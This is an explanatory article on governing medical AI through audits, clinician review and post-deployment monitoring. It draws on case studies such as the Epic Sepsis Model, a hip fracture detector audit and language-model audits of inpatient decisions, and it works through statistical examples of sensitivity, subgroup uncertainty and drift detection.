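# Auditing and clinician review as governance tools for medical AI

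## What auditing and clinician review are, and how they are meant to govern medical AI

Medical AI is software that uses patterns in past data to estimate a patient's risk, interpret a scan or write clinical text. Hospitals and regulators rely on two main tools to stop its mistakes from harming patients. An audit is a planned test of a model on many cases to find where, how often and for whom it fails. In clinician review, a doctor, nurse or other clinician checks a single output and can accept, change or reject it before it affects care. Much of the medical literature calls this "human in the loop" or "clinician in the loop". A clinician's decision not to follow the output is called an override.

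Auditing and clinician review are meant to make a medical AI system governable, which means that people can detect its errors and change or stop it, and that someone is accountable for it. The term comes from military policy, where the US Department of Defense included it in a set of AI principles in 2020 and NATO adopted a similar list. *Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence* (Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to medicine. The military standard requires that people be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Oniani and colleagues would like hospitals to be able to do this without disrupting ordinary care, which is hard once staff have built their routines around the software. They treat accountability as a separate principle, but the definition here includes it because an off switch protects people only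 if someone has a duty to use it.

### Three kinds of medical AI

A risk score estimates, from a patient's records, how likely a bad event is. One widely used example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American health-records company Epic Systems sells to hospitals. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and it is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version of the model at four health systems. The model gave every emergency and hospital patient there a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and alerted staff when the score crossed a threshold. Epic says 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025.

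Image-reading software looks for disease in scans, slides and photographs. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, as Lund University describes it, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

Generative systems write text, such as clinical notes, messages to patients and proposed diagnoses. The most familiar are AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In *The doctor's blind spot*, the newsletter writer mlib cites an estimate that roughly 30% of physician practices have adopted AI scribes, and a pilot at UC Davis in which about 95% of the notes were free of significant errors. At that rate, a doctor who signs twenty notes a day would sign about one with a significant error each day unless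 they caught it.

These products receive very different amounts of outside scrutiny before they are used in care. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, point out that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as medical device software, whereas the risk scores in emergency departments are often built in-house and unregulated, and the generative tools in primary care are often general-purpose products that no medical regulator oversees. Where no regulator oversees the software, the hospital's audit and the clinician's review may be the only checks on it.

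### How auditors score a model

Auditors score a model against a reference standard, which is the answer they treat as correct, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of an expert panel. They compare the model's output with this standard to sort every case into one of four boxes. The table uses invented numbers for a model that runs on 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
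| Model raises an alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Model raises no alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Only 40 of the 135 alerts, about 30%, concern someone who is ill, and the other 95 are false alarms. Healthy patients outnumber ill ones by nineteen to one, so a 10% error rate among them is enough to produce more false alarms than correct alerts. Accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. A model that never raised an alert would miss every ill patient but still be right about 950 patients, compared with 895 for this model.

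Real sepsis alerts follow this arithmetic closely. Wong and colleagues analysed 227,091 patient encounters and set the threshold at each health system so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity then ranged from 83% to 96%, and only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest specificity, at 96%, and one in five of its alerts was correct. Specificity at Oregon Health & Science University was 88%, but about one in four alerts was correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there. A hospital therefore cannot infer how reliable its alerts are from another hospital's results.

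Sensitivity and specificity can also describe a clinician, or a clinician and a model working together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual screening by two readers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The results for the AI group measure how radiologists performed with the software's help, so a hospital cannot use them to judge how the software would perform alone.

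All of these percentages depend on the reference standard, which is firmer for some diseases than for others. Missed breast cancers tend to be found later, so the MASAI researchers also counted interval cancers, which screening had missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sepsis has no comparable test. Wong and colleagues used a common clinical definition, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspected could not count as a case, so an alert for that patient would be recorded as a false alarm even if the model was right. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* scores the same model against several definitions of the disease. People choose the standard,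 so the soundness of an audit depends on their judgement.

### Governing as a loop of four steps

To keep a medical AI system under control, people must detect errors, judge them, correct or stop the system, and answer for the outcome. They repeat these steps for as long as the system is in use.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a case that shows how a reviewer goes through the four steps. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and thinks a nodule is a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. By disagreeing with the tool, the clinician has detected a possible error. Judging whether the tool is wrong is harder because there is no biopsy result yet, so the clinician must weigh the output against the image, the patient's history and the harm that an unnecessary procedure could do. If they override the tool, they have to document and justify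 the decision and reassure the patient. They are also accountable for the override, and may be liable if the tool was right and they delayed a cancer diagnosis. One person has to do all four steps in one appointment, and the override does not stop the tool from misreading another patient's cyst.

Auditors work through the loop more slowly and on a larger scale. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model came out in 2018 and spread to hundreds of hospitals. The clinicians' guide *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that when researchers tested the model at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. No clinician could have worked out either figure from their own patients. Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues found that it outperformed the original on every measure at all four of their sites.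 Yet in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still running the original. Auditors had detected and judged the fault, but they did not control the decisions needed to correct it.

An audit report, unlike an override, has no effect until somebody acts on it. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers and hospitals can respond. A developer can retrain the model or change its alert threshold or intended use. A hospital that bought the product cannot alter the model, but it can add human checks, restrict the product to certain patients or withdraw it.

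A review records the clinician's name and an audit provides evidence of what the hospital knew, but the law determines who is responsible for the outcome. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, describes a division of labour in which central bodies such as regulators do some of the governing, hospitals do some, and individual clinicians are left with much of it. Price considers clinicians poorly prepared for that burden.

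### Why the tools need each other

Clinician reviewers know things that no audit contains, such as that a patient is frightened, that a blood sample came from the wrong arm, or that the family has already decided against surgery. They also act in time to help the current patient, whereas an auditor's finding helps future patients. This matters because even a model with an excellent average score is wrong about some patients.

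Reviewers don't see patterns across cases. Liu and colleagues distinguish a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to err under certain conditions. In one of their examples, a model that diagnoses skin cancer from images might learn to detect the ink marks surgeons draw on skin instead of the features of the lesion. A dermatologist looking at one marked mole would see a suspicious lesion and a matching diagnosis from the model. Only someone who compared many marked and unmarked lesions could discover that the ink was causing the result.

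A good overall score can also conceal a failure mode, a problem that Liu and colleagues call hidden stratification. Suppose that 10 of the 50 ill patients in the table belong to a group in which the disease looks unusual, and that the model misses 6 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 40. Its sensitivity is 40% inside the group and 90% outside it, but still 80% overall. A doctor who treats one or two such patients a year cannot tell this pattern from bad luck. In a Lancet viewpoint excerpted in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that oversight built on single reviewers misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The stakes are higher when many clinics run the same system because, as Oniani and colleagues note, patients in all of them are exposed to the same error.

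Some errors never come before a reviewer. A clinician who checks the alerts in the table looks at 135 patients. The 10 whom the model missed are among the other 865, and nothing prompts anyone to look at those patients again. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of a model that detects hip fractures, where staff could not easily have detected most of the risks in their normal work. Auditors often rank each risk by its severity, its frequency and the chance that staff will notice it before it does harm, but in this audit they dropped the third criterion for that reason.

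Auditors depend on reviewers in turn. Once a model is in daily use, hospitals do not routinely establish the correct answer for every case, so auditors may have to rely on user feedback and reports of adverse events. Much of this evidence comes from clinicians who noticed something odd. It is weak, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and it becomes weaker if clinicians stop looking for errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can therefore damage both tools, because auditors never learn of the errors that reviewers miss.

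### Where the reliance on review came from

Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the idea of keeping a person in the loop came from engineering and appealed in medicine because it seemed to offer safety without delaying useful systems. Auditing also has roots in engineering. The ranking of risks in the hip fracture audit comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a process could break down.

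International guidance then made clinician review a norm. In its 2021 ethics guidance, which the UN telecommunications agency ITU (2022) reissued, the World Health Organization says that humans should keep full control of medical decisions and that clinicians should be able to override an AI system. The guidance also covers auditing. It says that developers and users have a continuous duty to monitor performance, and that an institution may have to stop using a system that does not work. The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and according to the hospital compliance guide *The EU AI Act*, oversight staff must have the power to deactivate a system.

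In the United States, clinician review also helps determine whether software is regulated as a medical device. A law of December 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, and one condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that software for urgent, critical decisions does not meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. For software that meets all the conditions, the prospect of a competent reviewer helps justify the absence of device regulation. This justification relies heavily on the reviewer, but Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems.

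Whether audit and review are enough to govern medical AI depends partly on how well people carry them out. Even when people do them well, one problem is that the reviewer may be less accurate than the model. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform humans who have access to the same systems, though such tasks cover only part of clinical practice. According to Medical Economics, an essay in JAMA in August 2026 went further, arguing that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make the results worse.

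The other challenge concerns divergence, which is any case where the model's output differs from the clinician's own judgement, whoever is right. An auditor who uses an expert panel as the reference standard counts every departure from the panel as the model's error, and a reviewer settles a disagreement by overriding the model or deferring to it. Both procedures assume there is an error to correct. There may be none when two treatments are equally defensible and the choice between them depends on what the patient values.

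## Auditing a model before it is used on patients

A hospital considering a model usually starts with the model's results on the developer's own test cases. Before the model influences care, the hospital also needs to know which patients it fails on, whether it works on local equipment, and what staff can do about its failures. Liu and colleagues describe a procedure for finding this out, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. The procedure has five steps: define the scope, map the system and its risks, collect documents, run tests, and draw up an action plan.

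*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to a model that detects hip fractures on emergency department X-rays. It gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.62 counts as a fracture. The team had trained the model on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They then compared it with five radiologists on 400 other images from the same hospital, half of which showed a fracture.

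The model's AUC was 0.994, and the radiologists' was 0.969. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model found 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm, and no doctor in the study matched either figure. The scoring put the radiologists at somewhat of a disadvantage, because an answer of "likely fracture, needs further imaging" did not count as finding the fracture. When the researchers counted such answers, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

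Many evaluations stop at results like these. The team also audited the model and found weaknesses that would have made it unsafe at another hospital.

### Scope, risks and documents

Auditors first write down what the model is for and what benefits it should bring. The hip model was meant to find fractures in emergency patients, who would then be admitted under the orthopaedic team and scanned further if needed. It could not assess hips containing surgical metal, which appeared in 18,981 of the 69,344 hip images in the hospital's archive. The hoped-for benefits were faster admission and surgery, and fewer unnecessary scans. A hospital using the same model for a different purpose would need to judge it by different results. Auditors also list any outcomes that must never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb.

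In the mapping step, auditors follow the patient and the data through the hospital and ask what could go wrong at each point. They need clinicians as well as engineers, because the harm from an error depends on what staff do next. In the hip audit, the team scored each risk for severity, from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and for frequency, from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They combined the scores to decide which risks to investigate first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the combined number as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it.

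Auditors collect documents such as earlier evaluations, the model's version history and a description of how the developer gathered and labelled the data. They also need to know what happens to an image between the scanner and the model, including which images the software rejects. They usually don't need the training data itself, because a model can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still do badly on new ones. A description of the data is more useful, because the model is likely to do worse on groups of patients who are scarce in it.

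### Three ways of looking for errors

In exploratory error analysis, an expert examines the model's errors one by one and looks for something they share. A radiologist who did this for the hip model noticed that several of the ten errors involved abnormal bones. The team had not planned to test patients with abnormal bones as a group, but it went back through the 400 images and found six with severely deformed hip joints or Paget's disease, a disorder that distorts bone. The model had been wrong about half of them, compared with 2.5% of all the images.

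The model had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would easily have seen. To investigate, the auditors used heat maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influenced the output. The maps highlighted the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck but seldom the outer edge, even where a fracture had visibly broken the outer edge. The auditors suspect that displaced fragments can line up to resemble the curve of an intact bone, but they had only one such case, and heat maps are known to be unreliable. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors treat a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it for a bad reason, because the same reasoning is likely to fail on later patients.

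In subgroup testing, auditors choose groups in advance and score the model separately on each. Groups can be based on patient characteristics, such as age and sex, or on the task, such as the type of fracture or the make of scanner. Task-based groups often require an expert to label the images first. The hip model did slightly worse in patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. The radiologists had a higher AUC than the model in only one preselected group, subtle fractures (0.982 to 0.964), and that group contained only nine fractures. The auditors could not test for differences by race or ethnicity because the hospital's data did not record them.

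A model for finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays shows why task-related groups matter. Liu and colleagues report that its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without one. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, and the model had learned to detect the drain. It therefore did worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those doctors had already diagnosed. Comparing the model's performance by age or sex would not have revealed this problem.

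Adversarial testing means changing an input, or choosing an especially difficult one, to see whether the model fails. In computer security it is used to anticipate attackers, but medical auditors more often use it to check whether a detail that should not matter affects the result. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which the position of the patient's shoulders and the small markers that show left and right could mislead a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Auditors who cannot submit altered images to a model can collect real examples of the cases they expect to be hardest.

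### How much a small subgroup can show

Suppose auditors test a model on 500 ill patients and it detects the illness in 450 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. Fifty of the 500 belong to one subgroup, and the model detects the illness in 35 of those, or 70%. Among the 450 patients outside the subgroup, it detects 415 cases, or 92.2%. Because the subgroup makes up only a tenth of the cases, its poor result lowers the overall sensitivity by about two percentage points.

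The 70% is uncertain because a different fifty patients would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% interval gives a range for the true value, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95% of such tests. Here the range is about 56% to 81%. The auditors can be fairly confident that the model does worse in this subgroup, but they cannot tell whether it misses a fifth of these patients or more than two-fifths.

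Estimates from smaller groups are even less precise. If the subgroup had ten ill patients and the model found seven, the interval would run from about 40% to 89%, which almost reaches the overall figure. To measure a sensitivity of 70% to within five percentage points, auditors would need about 320 ill patients from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of ill patients and 5% of all patients are ill, they would have to test the model on about 64,000 people.

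Auditors who check many subgroups will also find some differences that are due to chance. If a model works equally well in twenty groups, a conventional statistical test will still flag one of them on average. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a bad subgroup result as a lead to follow up in a larger sample. The hip model's 50% error rate rests on three errors in six patients, with a confidence interval from about 19% to 81%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable, and say they were looking for possible failures. The findings seem adequate for deciding what to investigate next, but six patients are too few to estimate an error rate that a hospital could plan around.

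### From findings to an action plan

Auditors finish by comparing what they found with the intended use and deciding what has to change. The hip model's auditors recommended watching for false alarms in patients with deformed thigh bones, and excluding those patients if more cases confirmed the problem. A hospital can exclude a group only if staff can recognise its members before the model runs. Excluded patients also do not get whatever benefit the model brings. Liu and colleagues warn that exclusion could create a two-tier service if the same groups keep losing out.

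Sometimes staff can change the input instead. If a model reacts to the left and right markers on X-rays, the radiology department can put them in a standard position or remove them. Developers can also retrain a model on more cases of the kind it gets wrong, although a large change may need new approval from a regulator.

Hospitals can also agree on a minimum level of performance before they switch a model on, and withdraw it at once if it falls below that level. Setting this limit early avoids an argument later, when staff may already depend on the model and withdrawing it suddenly could do harm. Liu and colleagues also want auditors to report errors that other safeguards caught in time, because another hospital may not have those safeguards. The plan should include a date for the next audit, since performance can drift after the model goes into use.

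### Local validation and silent trials

Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own patients, usually by running it on past records and comparing its outputs with what turned out to be true. The hip model shows why even a model that has done well elsewhere needs this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested it on 81 images from Stanford, 40 of them with fractures. Its AUC was 0.980, so it still ranked nearly all the fractures above the healthy hips. But it gave many of the fractures lower scores than it had given fractures in Adelaide, and a quarter of them fell below the threshold of 0.62. Sensitivity therefore dropped from 95.5% to 75.0%, which the researchers considered too low for clinical use.

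Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity at Stanford to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the results, so a hospital would have to confirm it on new patients. A buyer who looked only at the AUC would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, regardless of the threshold.

Past records are also limited because somebody has already decided what to record. With ultrasound, the person holding the probe chooses the image the software analyses. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, tested how much this matters. They had 20 medical students and doctors in Copenhagen scan the same five patients, each with a lump in the thyroid gland. One lump was cancerous. After each scan, the operator picked an image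 and ran S-Detect, a program built into the ultrasound machine that labels a lump as possibly benign or possibly malignant.

S-Detect was right 71.3% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% with some operators to 100% with others. A program that called every lump benign would have scored 80%, because four of the five lumps were benign. S-Detect recognised the cancer in only 15% of scans. The operators' experience made no clear difference to the program's accuracy, which was 74.4% for students and 72.2% for the most experienced group, even though that group scored much higher on scanning skill.

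With five patients, each lump moves an operator's score by 20 percentage points, so a range this wide could arise even if no operator was consistently better than another. Five patients are also too few to estimate S-Detect's general accuracy. There is stronger evidence that the program's answer about the same lump varied with who took the image. It labelled one benign lump correctly in 55% of scans. Most earlier studies used images that very experienced operators took and selected, so they could not have measured this variation.

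The same problem affects other kinds of image. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a model that assessed 100 slides of thyroid cells. Its AUC was 0.978 on images from a slide scanner and 0.895 on images from a smartphone. Training on images with varied colours raised the smartphone AUC to 0.960.

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data, but the clinicians caring for the patients do not see its outputs. This is the closest a hospital can get to real use without exposing patients to the model's errors. The trial tests whether the data arrive on time and in the right form, which a hospital cannot check with old records. Hiding the outputs also prevents them from affecting the outcomes used to judge the model. Staff who see an alert may treat the patient and prevent the event it predicted, which makes a correct alert look like a false alarm.

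In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format differed from the development data. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial patients. A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to the outputs, so a model that passes one may still fail to improve care.

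### Two audits that changed practice

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) audited a risk score from Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. American health systems used the score to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care, so the score underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score that automatically qualified patients for consideration, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

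The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who used cost as the reference standard would have passed it. The researchers found the bias only because they also compared the score with measures of health. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84% in tests. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about the score soon after publication. In 2024, a US health department rule against discrimination required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce such bias in their decision tools.

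The second audit, a 2021 test of the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, found that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. The researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. Of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, the model identified 183, or 7%, in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. Most of its other correct alerts were for patients staff were already treating.

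The health news site STAT reported that the version Epic released the following year relied less on antibiotic orders, which are a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection. It also reported that Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Wong and colleagues found that the rebuilt model performed better, but many of Epic's customers kept the old one.

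### When the system is a language model

A fracture detector gives one answer per image, which an auditor can mark right or wrong. A language model may suggest a diagnosis, two tests, a drug and a discharge date in one reply, and several different replies may be acceptable. Auditors have to judge each recommendation separately and check for any that the model should have made but did not. The scope of the audit is also harder to define, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use until the hospital chooses one.

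An auditor can also test whether non-clinical details affect a model's advice by changing one such detail in a case and submitting it again. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models changed their treatment advice because of non-clinical changes to a patient's message, or gave different recommendations for equivalent patients from different social groups.

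In their own audit, Chen and colleagues tested language models on decisions made during a hospital stay. They released the evidence in stages, and at each stage the model had to recommend tests, treatment and whether the patient should stay in hospital. Most tests instead give the model the whole case and score its final diagnosis. The audit used 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, an American research database, and 108 written teaching cases from the ASCENT collection. Seven AI systems worked through the Chinese cases and four through the others.

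Three people with clinical backgrounds rated each decision in a sample of 300 runs, where a run is one system's work on one case. They used only the evidence available at that stage, although they knew the final diagnosis. They scored potential harm from 0 to 3, and the researchers called a decision potentially unsafe if it scored 2 or more. Senior physicians settled the largest disagreements.

Among runs on the Chinese cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one potentially unsafe decision, compared with 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action, such as giving a drug early to prevent clots. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most capable systems tested, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

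These percentages count runs with at least one bad decision, so they tend to rise with the number of decisions in a case. The ASCENT cases had fewer than three stages on average, the Chinese cases nearly five and the MIMIC-IV cases nearly six, which may explain some of the difference in their percentages. The strongest systems also handled only the Chinese cases. No patient received care based on the recommendations, and no doctor was there to reject them, so the results measure exposure to risk rather than injuries. They still show that an audit of final diagnoses can miss dangerous advice.

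Rating thousands of decisions takes clinicians a lot of time, so auditors are tempted to use another language model as the judge. Chen and colleagues compared such a judge's ratings with their clinical ratings. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinical reference standard. Clinicians assigned a lower level of harm to 71% of the decisions that the judge rated severely harmful. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge and clinicians scored 0.21 on whether a decision was unsafe and 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable.

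An automated judge can still save work if clinicians check a sample of its ratings. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 1,000 decisions as unsafe. Clinicians review 50 of the flagged decisions and agree that 20 (40%) are unsafe. They also review 50 that the judge passed and find 3 (6%) unsafe. Applying each rate to its group of 500 gives 200 unsafe decisions among those flagged and 30 among the rest, or 23% of all decisions. Chen and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method, sampling whole runs. The method corrects the overall rate but does not show which of the unchecked ratings are wrong.

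The clinical ratings are uncertain too. In a pilot, ten raters judged the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was moderate or severe was only 0.16 on a similar scale. Auditors who report a rate of unsafe decisions should therefore state who set the standard and how those people resolved disagreements. Some disagreements may have no single right answer.

### Who audits, and what they can see

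Liu and colleagues do not settle who should carry out an audit. Possible auditors differ in how much information they can access and in what they stand to lose from a bad result.

| Auditor | Usual access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, training data and all earlier test results | Low, because it gains from a good result |
| Hospital | Its own patients' records and the model's outputs, but rarely the code | Moderate, because it does not sell the model but may have paid for it and rely on the vendor |
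| Outside body | Whatever the developer or a hospital agrees to share | High, unless the developer pays for the audit or controls publication |

Developers can audit their own work honestly, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did when they published the failures of the hip model they had built. But a developer who finds a serious fault can usually decide whether to disclose it. The Michigan researchers tested a product their own hospital had bought, while Obermeyer and colleagues worked as outside researchers with one health system's records. Neither team needed the code, because each could compare the model's scores with what happened to patients.

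Liu and colleagues want developers to give hospitals a way to submit test cases and see the outputs. Auditors call this a black-box audit, and Liu and colleagues think it provides most of the benefit of full access. Even with this access, privacy rules can limit testing. The terms for using MIMIC-IV prohibit researchers from sending its records to public AI services, so Chen and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 Sol on them. They point out that the systems hospitals are most likely to buy are the hardest to examine on this kind of data.

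Hospitals also need people who can carry out an audit, which requires clinical, statistical and computing skills that medical schools do not teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI systems regularly, but Liu and colleagues note concerns that suitably trained clinicians are rare.

The best recent figures on local testing come from surveys of American hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that in 2024, 65.6% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 52.9% had tested most or all of them for bias. About a third (32.6%) did not test most of their models for accuracy or bias or monitor most of them after deployment.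 The University of Minnesota's figures from the 2023 survey are 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, so testing for bias in particular seems to be spreading.

These are hospitals' own reports, and about half of those surveyed in 2024 did not respond. The answers also do not show how good the tests were. A hospital that checked a model on 200 records would count the same as one that ran a silent trial for a year. In a scientific advisory in *Circulation*, Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) write that health systems vary considerably in how they validate models locally and assess them for bias.

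The survey questions about testing covered predictive models, but hospitals have since adopted generative ones quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. Of the hospitals using it, 85% got at least some of their tools from companies other than their records supplier. Some early adopters had little practice in auditing. In the 2024 survey, 28.2% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models were already using generative AI.

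## Monitoring a model after deployment

An audit measures how a model performs with the patients, equipment and software that a hospital has at the time. If any of these changes, the model's error rate can change even if nobody has altered the model. This change in performance over time is called drift, and hospitals monitor models in use to find it before it harms many patients.

### Why a passed audit expires

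*From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment, patients and clinical practice among the causes of drift. If a hospital replaces the diagnosis code that a risk score uses to recognise kidney disease, the score will treat new kidney patients as if their kidneys were healthy. The COVID-19 pandemic changed many of these things at once, and models built before it performed unpredictably.

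*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a good overall score can hide a decline at one hospital, on one generation of equipment or in one patient group. The same can happen in an audit.

Vendors also update their products, and the hospital's audit then describes a version it no longer uses. The gastroenterology review recommends that hospitals require approval for each update, record the version, test it against criteria set in advance and be able to go back to the old one. This only works if the hospital knows about the update. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals may not know when a vendor has changed the model underneath a product.

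### What a monitoring loop contains

Before monitoring starts, a hospital has to decide what to log, which cases to check, who judges whether the model was right, what result triggers action and what the action will be. For the hip fracture model, the log could include each image's score, the X-ray machine, the software version and the radiologist's report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that hospitals also track signals including alert rates, clusters of overrides, near-miss reports and the time staff take to deal with each output. Much of this is easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether the model was right.

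Someone has to check a deployed model's answers against a reference standard. A hospital could, for example, draw 100 hip images at random each month and have radiologists read them without seeing the model's answers, using later scans to settle doubtful cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives senior clinicians and safety teams the job of interpreting the results weekly or monthly, and also after incidents and software updates. They have to distinguish drift from chance and from other causes, such as heavy workloads or poor training.

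The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) says health systems should at least require monitoring on a fixed schedule, name the metrics, and set thresholds that trigger a formal decision about whether to keep the tool. The response to a problem depends on its cause. If a new X-ray machine produces darker images, the department may be able to correct its settings while a second radiologist reads every image. If an update caused the problem, the hospital can return to the previous version or switch the model off.

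*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) calls for a plan for the hospital to remove a system safely if it fails or its vendor goes out of business. For systems that keep learning and that nobody can monitor, it suggests short licences that end unless the system passes a new evaluation. Removal is harder if staff can no longer do the work themselves, so Kellogg and colleagues want clinicians to practise important tasks regularly without AI.

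Somebody also has to be in charge of monitoring. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* describes how this responsibility can spread across departments until users' complaints no longer reach anyone with the authority to change the system.

### How long a change takes to detect

Suppose a model's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. A hospital would need to check about 390 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase (80% power). This assumes it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate has not risen (a one-sided 5% level). Among those 390 cases, it would expect about eight errors at the old rate and about 16 at the new one.

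At 100 checked cases a month, the test takes nearly four months. If the model handles 10,000 cases a month, it makes about 780 additional errors in that time. Detection is much slower in small groups. A group that makes up a tenth of patients contributes ten checked cases a month, so the same test would take more than three years unless the hospital sampled that group more heavily.

Instead of waiting for 390 cases, the hospital might raise an alarm after any month with five or more errors in 100 cases. At the old error rate, chance alone would produce such a month about one time in twenty, so the hospital would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the error rate doubled, the hospital would have only a 37% chance of catching it in any given month.

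A control chart is a better way to use the monthly results. It tracks a statistic over time and raises an alarm when the statistic reaches a set limit. One common type is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small departures from the expected result. For this model, the steps are:

1. Choose a reference value between the acceptable and unacceptable results. The hospital expects two errors per 100 cases and wants to detect four, so it uses three.
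2. Each month, subtract three from the number of errors and add the result to the running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that a long good spell cannot hide a later decline.
4. Investigate when the total reaches the limit, which here is four.

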